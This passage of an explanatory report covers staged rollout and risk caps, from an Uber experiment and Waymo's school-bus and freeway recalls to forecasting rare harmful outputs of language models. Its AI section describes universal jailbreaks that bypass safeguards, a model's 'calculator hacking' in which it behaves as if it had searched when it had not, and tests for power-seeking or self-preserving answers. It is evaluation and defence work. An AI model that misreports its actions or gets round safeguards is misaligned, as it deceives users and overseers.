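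Suppose 10,000 users have had the feature, another 10,000 are in the control group, and about 70% of users place an order. Ignoring any earlier beliefs about the feature, s is about 0.65 percentage points. With C at 1,000 orders, the rule gives:

| Observed change in the share of users who order | Largest total number of users | Size of the next phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points lower | 75,000 | 65,000 |
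| No change | 120,000 | 110,000 |
| 0.5 points higher | 300,000 | 290,000 |

More data also reduces s, so the phases grow even if the observed difference stays at zero. The rule can't release a feature to more than 50% of users, because the control group needs the other half. The last step to 100% depends on whether the test has enough data to detect a harmful change of a given size.

The formula resembles the one for a mileage cap, K ÷ U, but C limits only the additional harm compared with the old version, while K limits all the harm the fleet causes.

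Zhao and colleagues tested the rule in 200 trials on simulated data and 200 on data from a real Uber rollout, after artificially worsening the new version by 5% on average. With R at 10%, the rule worked roughly as intended: losses exceeded C in about 10% of the simulated trials and 12% of those with real data. But a simple timetable of 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% did no worse, exceeding C in 5% and 12% of trials, respectively.

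The rule's main advantage was speed. On the real data, it detected the worse version in an average of 44 hours, compared with 58 for the timetable, and released a harmless version to everyone in 52 hours instead of 67. Zhao and colleagues nonetheless recommend starting with a timetable, which they consider safe enough for most business purposes.

### Why the rule fails for rare injuries

For a fleet, N would be miles driven and δ the change in serious injuries per mile. The normal distribution is a good approximation for thousands of orders, but not for a first phase that will probably contain no serious injuries. If neither the updated cars nor the control group injures anyone, the data show no difference and no variation, so m and s are both zero. The formula then divides C by zero and sets no limit. This amounts to taking 300,000 miles without an injury as proof that the new release is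 exactly as safe as the old one.

The rule of three avoids this mistake but leads to the opposite problem. After 300,000 miles without a serious injury, it gives an upper bound of 10 serious injuries per million miles. With a tolerance of 0.5 expected injuries, the total may not exceed 50,000 miles. The fleet has already driven more than that in the first phase, so the evidence from that phase alone could never justify a second.

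So the developer has to rely on what it believed beforehand. In the Uber example, with the paper's weight on prior beliefs, data from 10,000 users would account for 95% of the estimate. For a fleet, prior beliefs account for most of the estimate instead. If the developer's confidence in the new release is equivalent to 30 million miles of experience, the first phase adds only 1% to that. The size of the next phase then depends almost entirely on the readiness review that the rollout was supposed to check.

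Another difficulty is that injuries may arrive in clusters. Zhao and colleagues adjust for one user making many visits to the app, but this adjustment can't account for a storm or blackout that never occurred during the first phase. They do warn that a feature tested in a couple of cities can still cause trouble when it reaches the rest.

Uber could also see its losses in hourly data and turn the feature off, whereas a developer may not learn for weeks that one of its cars broke the law. Accepting a 10% chance of losing 1,000 or more orders is a commercial decision, but accepting the same chance of injuring some number of pedestrians would need a different kind of justification.

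### The school bus defect of 2025

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release dated 20 August. Waymo's software was already designed to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how it predicted what other road users were about to do, so it sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were flashing.

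Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. Through field monitoring, it found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and passed a bus whose stop arm was still extended. In October engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it gradually between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December the Safety Board decided on a recall of 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions.

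It isn't clear from the report whether Waymo used a small first phase before the broad deployment in September, but such a phase could easily have missed the defect. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA, so the faulty software covered roughly 16 million miles. Twelve citations over that distance is 0.75 per million miles, so a first phase of 300,000 miles would have had only a one in five chance of producing any. Counting every school bus encounter would have been a better test, because the car's behaviour was wrong whether or not anyone issued a citation.

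Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the school district to Waymo, listed 19 cases of cars passing school buses since the start of the school year, compared with Waymo's 12 citations. In one, a car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Either Waymo was counting differently, or some of the cars had passed buses for other reasons.

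Human drivers break this law too. The same district records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Waymo's 1.5 a week would be less than 1% of that, but the comparison means little without data on how often each group meets a stopped bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how often each of its cars does.

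### Violations after the fix

In its letter, the Austin school district complained that five of the 19 violations happened after 5 November, when Waymo had told the district that updates were in place. The last of the 19 was recorded by 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. All five therefore happened during the rollout, and the cars involved may not have had the fix yet. NHTSA asked Waymo which software each car was running.

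Even so, Austin had 3.5 violations a week during those ten days, up from about 1.3. The increase could be chance, given such small numbers, or the result of more cars on the road.

Violations continued after every car had the fix. The district reported one on 1 December, in which the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Another, on 12 January 2026, had a cause that the fix couldn't have removed. According to a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and asked remote staff whether it was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers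 also passed the bus.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the problem. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA opened the query because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

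The fix may have lowered the rate of violations per mile even though most of the violations came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while violations could accumulate for at least four months after the fix, in a growing fleet. But the recall was supposed to eliminate a specific behaviour, so a lower rate would not be enough if that behaviour was still occurring. NHTSA will have to distinguish violations caused by a failed fix from those with other causes, such as the wrong answer in January.

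A phased rollout couldn't have shown in advance whether the fix worked. If Waymo updated its cars at a steady pace between 5 and 17 November, those with the fix drove about 1.7 million miles during the rollout. If the fix had done nothing, they would still have had a 28% chance of driving those miles without a citation.

### The cost of fixing slowly

Phasing protects the public from a bad release by keeping most cars on the old software, but if the old software is dangerous, phasing also exposes the public to it for longer. During the rollout of the school bus fix, cars without the fix drove about 1.7 million miles. At the earlier citation rate, that distance would be expected to produce 1.3 more citations.

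An immediate update has its own risk, since the fix might introduce a new fault. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a fault that causes ten equally serious incidents per million miles and takes five days to discover. If the whole fleet gets the update at once, it drives 1.4 million miles in those five days and has 14 incidents. In a steady 12-day rollout, the updated cars drive 0.3 million miles in the first five days and have 3 incidents. Phasing avoids 11 incidents if the fault exists, or 1.1 on average. That is slightly less than the 1.3 incidents it adds by delaying the fix. With a 15% chance of a new fault, phasing would be the better choice.

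The calculation suggests that an urgent fix needs a different plan from an ordinary release. Waymo could, for example, install it on 10% of cars for one day and then on the rest. Cars with the old software would drive only about 260,000 miles that day. The updated cars would drive 29,000, enough to reveal a gross error, such as a tenfold increase in an indicator that normally occurs 100 times per million miles. Keeping the fix small also helps. Waymo's November update included other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, and each of them could have introduced a new fault.

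Most of the delay in this case, however, came before the rollout began. Of the 56 days between the first known event and the end of the rollout, 38 passed before the decision to issue a fix, and another six before the first car received it. Even an instant update on 5 November would have come more than six weeks after the first known event.

Waymo could have limited the danger throughout this time by changing where or when its cars drove. Austin's school district asked it to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the problem was solved. Four days later, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend service and said that its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

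The district's demand would have stopped Waymo's service in Austin for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. A narrower restriction could have kept the cars away from known school bus stops at pickup times while leaving the rest of the city open. Waymo could then have rolled out the fix as cautiously as it liked, because its cars would have been away from most school buses. It did this on freeways in 2026, restricting driving first and updating the software afterwards.

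## Cutting back after approval: Waymo's freeway service in 2026

Waymo introduced freeway rides gradually. From 2024, it offered driverless freeway rides only to its employees. In 2025, it added freeway driving to its service in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. By November 2026, it also offered freeway trips in Austin and Miami. Between April and November 2026, its cars entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times, and Waymo twice stopped all freeway driving.

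This mistake is more dangerous on a freeway than on a city street. At 65 mph a car covers 95 feet every second, and a closed lane may have people working in it.

### Phoenix in April, the Bay Area in May

On 11 April a Waymo car in Phoenix failed to recognise a ramp closure sign and drove into a freeway construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee, which deals with problems in cars already on the road, began reviewing the six events on 20 April, according to the amended recall report that Waymo filed with NHTSA in July. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved its awareness of closures and its response to them. The restriction applied only to Phoenix, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026).

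Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, pointed out that Waymo took no apparent action immediately after the first event. Some delay is understandable because a single missed sign could be a fluke, but five in one day are much harder to explain by chance.

Waymo's cars outside Phoenix had the same driving system, so restricting one city made sense only if the problem was local, for example if certain ramps in Phoenix had confusing signs. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes where crews were working.

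The Bay Area failures were somewhat different. In Phoenix, the cars missed the ramp signs for planned closures, which Waymo could in principle have known about beforehand. In the Bay Area, the cars were already on the freeway and drove between the cones marking off a closed lane next to them. Waymo said the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. A better list of planned closures might have kept the cars away from these sites, but it wouldn't have corrected the software's priorities.

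One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS about a ride he took that month with his fiancée from San Mateo to San Francisco. Their car sped up in a construction zone while police chased it, then left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. Slade thought they were going to die. Waymo gave him three free rides after the trip.

### Who decided what

The Field Safety Committee met on 19 May, the day after the seven entries, and suspended freeway driving in every market until Waymo had found and addressed the causes. The Safety Board, which had approved the service, reviewed the issue on 1 June, asked for more information about how the cars behaved around construction zones, and decided on a recall on 8 June.

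The two bodies can work at different speeds because they make different decisions. The committee can act on a day's evidence, since Waymo can lift a restriction as easily as it imposes one. In a recall, Waymo formally tells the government that its cars have a safety defect, and it must then fix the defect and report on the fix. The Board took three weeks from the Bay Area events to its decision, but the cars were off the freeways for almost all of that time, so the delay exposed hardly anyone to the defect. In the school bus case of 2025, Waymo kept its cars running while it worked on a fix, so the delay exposed far more people to risk.

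Recall 26E035 covered all 3,871 Waymo vehicles capable of driverless freeway driving. NHTSA received Waymo's report but didn't order the recall, and Waymo had to amend the report once a remedy existed.

When Waymo first filed the report in June, it had no software fix to describe. It told NHTSA, in the field for how it had corrected newly built cars, that they "operate using the latest scope of operation". The restriction therefore served as the interim remedy, as it had for flooding in April.

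### The June fix and the return to freeways

Waymo's new software recognised freeway construction zones better and ranked them above other freeway hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone, which can still reduce the harm if the car has already entered the wrong lane. Outside the driving software, Waymo improved how it identified planned construction zones and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one.

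Waymo installed the software between 16 and 29 June. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, 37 days after the suspension and four days before the last car had the update. The return was probably gradual, because *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) still described it as beginning on 29 July.

Waymo needed more than five weeks without an entry, driving as much on freeways as before, to be reasonably confident that the fix had helped at all. The 13 entries in spring happened on only three of the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. It's better to count days than cars, because cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure. If the fix had done nothing and the cars drove as much on freeways as before, Waymo could expect three such days in the next 38 and would have a 5% chance of seeing none. With half as much freeway driving, it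 needed more than ten weeks without an entry to be as confident.

In its November recall, Waymo counted entries only from 1 October, more than three months after the cars began to return. If there were none before then, the fix must have looked successful by late summer. The service may have been too small in summer to encounter many closures, and the problem may have come back as the service grew. Outsiders would need Waymo's monthly freeway mileage to check this.

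### Eleven more entries in the autumn

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, Rivers reported from the recall documents. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports that the software misinterpreted the cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles that closed off these lanes.

The eight presumably include two incidents that drew attention in early November. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes the entries as separate, so the cars may have arrived one after another.

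The next day, California Highway Patrol officers were conducting a "traffic break" on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, using their cars to slow or stop all the traffic behind them. A Waymo tried to overtake them and briefly drove on the shoulder before the police blocked its way. A video of this spread quickly online.

Waymo responded on 6 November by narrowing the cars' scope of operation to reduce their exposure to freeway closures, but kept the freeway service running. On 9 November, three more cars drove into areas that road crews had marked off with cones, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Waymo added restrictions on 10 and 11 November. By 11 November, all 4,488 of its vehicles had the interim remedy, which keeps them off freeways.

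An order from California's DMV barring Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways also took effect on 11 November. The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo then announced a pause in freeway rides in all its other markets. Because the company's own restrictions and the state's order came within two days of each other, it's hard to tell whether Waymo would have left the freeways completely without the order.

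Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November. A spokesperson described it to Engadget as one of the "standard steps" in the company's approach to safety. At the end of November, Waymo still had no final remedy. It continues to test on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, so it can keep collecting evidence while they are there to prevent the harm.

The June software may have helped somewhat. Waymo recorded 13 entries in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn, when it had more cars. The difference is too small, and the entries are too clustered, to show an improvement. A modest reduction would still be a failure, because the recall was supposed to stop the cars from driving through construction zones.

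### Why the restriction of 6 November failed

Like the flooding restriction in April, this one could work only where Waymo predicted the danger correctly, whereas a complete pause needs no prediction. The cars were no better at recognising a closed lane on 6 November than they had been the day before. Waymo was relying on keeping them away from closures, so any closure it missed was as dangerous as before.

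The restriction failed on Friday 6 November, its first working day. Entries had been happening about 1.5 times a week. If the narrower scope had prevented 90% of them, the expected number over the next three days would have been 0.06, with about a 6% chance of any entry. If it had prevented only half, the chance would have been 28%. Clustering lowers both chances, because the same number of entries then falls on fewer days. The restriction was therefore probably far less than 90% effective.

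Even a 90% reduction would have left one entry every six or seven weeks. That rate might be tolerable for a minor traffic violation, but less so for driving fast among road workers.

Roadworks are usually scheduled, although crews may start late, move cones or close a different lane. A traffic break can't be predicted, and it moves along the road with the police cars, so a car can respond correctly only if it recognises what the officers are doing.

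Waymo had the same difficulty with the second recall that it filed on 19 November. In May, one of its cars had stopped at a junction for a police officer's hand signal. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and when the way looked clear, the car set off and collided with another vehicle. Officers may direct traffic at any junction, so Waymo couldn't avoid the problem by keeping its cars out of certain areas. It had to correct the software, and completed the update on 6 November, about six months after the collision.

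In June, Koopman called the spring events a third case of a quick fix that failed, and the 6 November restriction looks like a fourth.

### What it took to trigger a restriction

Waymo restricted its service within a day or two when several cars failed on the same date. It responded far more slowly to entries that came one at a time:

| Entries | Next restriction | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in Phoenix, 11 April | Phoenix freeways, 20 April or later | At least 9 days |
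| 5 in Phoenix, 19 April | The same | At least 1 day |
| 7 in the Bay Area, 18 May | All freeways, 19 May | 1 day |
| The first in autumn, about 1 October | Partial, 6 November | About 5 weeks |
| 3 on US 101, 5 November | The same | 1 day |
| 3 on 9 November | All freeways, by 11 November | 1 to 2 days |

Publicity may have played a part too, since the restriction of 6 November came on the same day as the traffic break.

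By October, Waymo had already recalled its cars for this behaviour and declared it fixed, so each new entry was evidence that the fix had failed. This was much stronger evidence than the first missed sign in April, which made waiting for a cluster harder to justify.

A rule written in June could have prevented the delay. For example, Waymo could have decided to suspend freeway driving after any two entries within 30 days. That would very probably have taken the cars off the freeways before the incidents on US 101 and Interstate 280. But even a much improved fleet would sometimes have two entries in a month by chance, and under such a strict rule Waymo would have to stop the service each time.

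### California's new powers

In 2023 California's DMV got Cruise to halve its fleet, and since 2026 it has had more precise tools. The department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced on 28 April that the DMV may impose "targeted operational restrictions" on a company, including limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather, when public safety requires them.

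These are much the same limits that Waymo's Safety Board can set, so the regulator can now adjust a deployment that the company has already approved, instead of having to either suspend the permit or leave it alone. When one part of a service is dangerous and the rest works well, a regulator that can only shut the whole service down may wait too long, or may take thousands of cars off the streets because of a problem on freeways.

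The November order barred Waymo from freeways but left its street service in place. According to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*, DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions". The department cited incidents going back to May, when Waymo voluntarily suspended freeway driving. The DMV left the response to the company that month and stepped in only after the problem returned.

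The order applies only in California. Waymo halted freeway service in Phoenix, Austin and Miami voluntarily, so it could return to freeways there first. In June, Waymo alone decided when the fix was good enough. In California it now has to convince the DMV as well, which matters given how the June decision turned out.

The rules don't state how many incidents justify a restriction, or how a company can get one lifted. This lets the department act before it has good statistics, as it did in November, six days after the entries on US 101. A company also can't calculate in advance what record would trigger a limit, and the public can't check whether the department treats companies alike.

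The rules also give officials quicker ways to respond and better information. Local emergency officials can declare a temporary zone that automated vehicles may not enter. Within two minutes of being notified, companies must direct any cars inside the zone to leave, and the DMV may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars violate the zone. Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, whereas dispatchers once waited 53 minutes during the San Francisco blackout.

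Emergency zones work better for a fixed incident, such as a burning building, than for a traffic break, in which police cars form a moving roadblock. In two minutes, a car at 65 mph travels more than two miles, and the police cars will have moved too.

Police can now also issue a notice to the company when one of its cars commits a moving violation. Companies have to report miles travelled, system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. With mileage and incident counts, the DMV can calculate incident rates and see whether a restriction or a fix has changed them. Some rules took effect immediately, and the state is phasing in others.

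### What the restrictions achieved

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of the entries. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports this for the 13 entries in spring, and The Straits Times reports it for those in autumn. The restrictions can't be the reason, because all 24 entries happened on freeways where the cars were still allowed to drive.

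The clean record also doesn't show that the entries were harmless. By the rule of three, 24 entries without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of up to about 12% per entry. At the autumn rate of 1.9 entries a week, a 12% risk would mean a collision about every four weeks. The true risk may be far lower, but a developer that sets its limits by the upper confidence bound can't assume that it is.

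The two complete pauses prevented further entries. At the spring rate, the 37 days without freeway driving avoided about 13 entries. At the autumn rate, the pause that began on 11 November avoided about five by the end of the month. If each of those 18 entries had carried a 12% risk of collision, the pauses prevented about two collisions on average. These figures are rough because most of the recorded entries occurred on a few days.

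Waymo still carries passengers between the same places on routes that avoid freeways, so the pause moves much of the driving onto city streets, which may offset part of its benefit. At Waymo's rate so far, every million miles moved there would add an expected 0.67 injury crashes and remove however many would have happened on the freeway. Waymo hasn't driven enough freeway miles to publish a comparable rate for them. The case for the pause is that a crash at speed in a construction zone could be severe, and that Waymo had already tried a software fix and a partial restriction.

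## How risk grows with the use of an AI model

Developers of general-purpose AI models measure exposure in queries, users or tasks instead of miles, but the case for a gradual launch is much the same as for self-driving cars. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) describes deployment as a large increase in a model's exposure to the outside world, and recommends that developers increase it step by step as evidence of safety accumulates. The scale is very different, though. Waymo's fleet drives about 200 million miles a year, while people send language models billions of queries a day.

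### Rare outputs and billions of queries

Suppose every query has the same small probability p of producing a harmful output, independently of the others. The chance that none of n queries produces one is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a billion, the chance grows with use as follows:

| Queries | Expected harmful outputs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
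| 10 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 63% |
| 3 billion | 3 | 95% |
| 10 billion | 10 | over 99.9% |

For small p, the formula nearly equals 1 − e^(−pn), the probability of at least one serious injury in a robotaxi fleet.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output. On average, the model produces one harmful output a day. The chance of at least one is 63% on any day and exceeds 99.9% over a week.

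Ordinary tests are far too small to rule out such rates. By the rule of three, a developer needs three billion queries without a harmful output to show with 95% confidence that p is below one in a billion. A test of 1,000 queries with no harmful outputs gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,000. At that bound, the cap formula would allow 333 queries if the developer tolerated one expected harmful output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls direct sampling computationally infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

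The assumption of a single p is also unrealistic. Most queries have almost no chance of getting a harmful answer, but a few have a high chance. The same query can also get different answers, because models usually pick their words partly at random. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models with published weights, the numerical values that determine how a model behaves. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

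### Forecasting the worst queries from a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the AI developer Anthropic, uses these small probabilities to predict behaviour that a test is too short to show. In the study, a query's elicitation probability is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is more informative than a pass or fail, because it can be one in 10,000 even when every answer in the test was harmless.

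If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one bad output is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Much of this risk often comes from the few queries most likely to produce a harmful output. A larger deployment receives more queries, so its worst query is likely to be worse than any in the test. Jones and colleagues predict how much worse using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

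They first convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If one query in n scores above s, then:

log(1/n) = a × s + b

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. It follows that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast assumes that it will keep doing so:

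| Number of queries | Exponent | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | −1.19 | about 1 in 15 |

In this example, the queries in a small test almost never work, but a million queries include one that works about once in 15 tries.

To check such forecasts, the team had a version of Claude without refusal training write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case, then compared the forecast with the actual worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling thousands of answers.

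Forecasts of misuse risk at 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. For the worst query across all settings, 72% of forecasts were that close and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

The errors could still be large. Forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful output, made from 1,000 queries, were off by an average factor of about 20.

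In a more realistic experiment, the team counted any answer that contained a key piece of dangerous information. They correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether at least one query would get such an answer more than half the time. They also tested 100,000 sets of instructions that told the model to act as, say, a sales or medical assistant. They predicted fairly well how likely the worst set was to make the model choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer, but only on multiple-choice questions.

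The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, which is plausible but untested. They also suggest updating the forecast during deployment to estimate how much longer the model can run at low risk. A developer could use that estimate to set a query cap and revise it as evidence came in.

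### Better estimates in 2026

Relying on a fixed sentence was a limitation, because a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many different words. Angell and colleagues instead estimate the probability of any harmful answer by importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and correct for the difference. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer 100 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one hundredth of an occurrence. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

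They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, but the worst of 25 paraphrases raised it to 19%. A developer that tests a single wording can therefore underestimate the risk by several orders of magnitude. Estimates from 30% of the paraphrased requests reliably predicted the worst cases among the other 70%, but both groups came from the same set.

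In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often rare behaviors occur without access to a model's internals. They break a rare event into more likely steps, so that a one-in-10,000 event becomes, for example, four successive one-in-ten events. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often twelve models produce extremely long answers, and how often ten of those models repeat themselves endlessly. However, their prompts come from an artificial distribution. They present the results as a way to compare models and warn against reading them as rates in real use, so a developer can't put these numbers into a cap formula.

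To estimate before release how often a model will misbehave, a developer needs to test it on queries like those users will send. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had a new model write another. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of comparable cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts.

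Predicting the actual rate was harder. Across 20 categories for the GPT-5.4 model, the simulation did no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2. A query cap based on that forecast would have been 21 times too high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

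Rates also changed during a model's deployment, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this, but the rates also depend on what people ask, much as a fleet's crash rate depends on where and when it drives.

Even a simulation of this size misses very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has a 10% chance of including it. The threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003% of traffic, so an undetected kind could still occur up to about 30,000 times in a billion conversations.

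### Breaking down the harm from deliberate misuse

Most harmful outputs probably hurt nobody, because the reader ignores them or could have found the same information elsewhere. For deliberate misuse, a developer has to estimate how many people want to cause harm and how often the model would help them succeed:

expected harm = malicious users × attempts per user × chance of success × damage per success

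Suppose a model has 10 million users, of whom 100 are malicious. Each malicious user makes two attempts a year, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and each success does $100 million of damage. The expected number of successes is 100 × 2 × 0.001 = 0.2 a year, so the expected damage is $20 million a year.

The developer could respond in several ways:

| Measure | Users served | Malicious users | Expected successes per year |
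|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 million | 100 | 0.2 |
| Admit only half of the users, at random | 5 million | 50 | 0.1 |
| Vet users, rejecting 90% of malicious and 5% of ordinary ones | 9.5 million | 10 | 0.02 |
| Improve safeguards so that success is five times less likely | 10 million | 100 | 0.04 |

The general cap halves the risk but shuts out five million people, nearly all of them harmless. The cap would have to shut out nine million to match vetting. Vetting works better because it lowers the malicious share of users from one in 100,000 to about one in 950,000.

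These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of both measures. A determined attacker may apply early for one of the limited places, so a cap may exclude fewer than half of the malicious users. Attackers can also steal a vetted person's account, and vetting works badly if malicious applicants' records look like everyone else's.

### A safety case with numbers

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a more detailed version for a hypothetical developer. Clymer works at the research group Redwood Research, and several of the others are at the UK's AI Security Institute. They combine malicious users and attempts into a single number, a, the expected attempts per year. With D as the damage per success, the yearly risk is:

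a × D × average chance of success

The average accounts for how long people are willing to try, since someone who spends six months on an attack is more likely to succeed than someone who gives up after three weeks. Clymer and colleagues calculate the risk with the model and subtract the risk without it, which excludes attacks that would have succeeded anyway.

In this approach, safeguards work by slowing attackers down. An attacker who needs answers to 60 requests and can use three a day would take 20 days without safeguards. If getting around the safeguards adds half a day per request, the same progress takes 50 days. An attacker who would give up after a month would then stop before getting all 60 answers.

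To measure the delay, the developer pays testers to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long it takes them. A separate team tries to open new accounts after a ban. Identity checks matter because a ban barely slows an attacker who can open a new account in five minutes.

The example assumes novices who have less than $30,000 and spend more than two weeks on an attempt. The developer updates its safeguards every 24 hours and allows itself a month to deal with a rising risk. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak appears, a trick that bypasses the safeguards for almost any request. The estimated risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit, so the developer has enough time to repair the safeguards or, as a last resort, restrict access.

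Clymer and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration and call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The three months look optimistic because the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't lead to more attempts. A jailbreak that anyone can copy from the internet could well encourage people who would not otherwise have tried. Clymer and colleagues also accept that a month would be too slow if an attacker could do large-scale damage within days.

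The example also suggests that a daily query limit per person does little against such attackers. The example assumes that a novice can use at most three successful answers a day, because other work takes up the rest of their time. A limit of 100 queries a day might slow the search for a jailbreak, but it wouldn't slow an attacker who already had one.

### Where the comparison with vehicles fails

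People who want to misuse an AI model look for its weaknesses, and can reword a request or repeat it thousands of times, whereas pedestrians rarely look for ways to make a robotaxi hit them. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues assume that users don't adapt in this way. A clean record over a billion queries is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the failure rate may jump the day after someone publishes a jailbreak.

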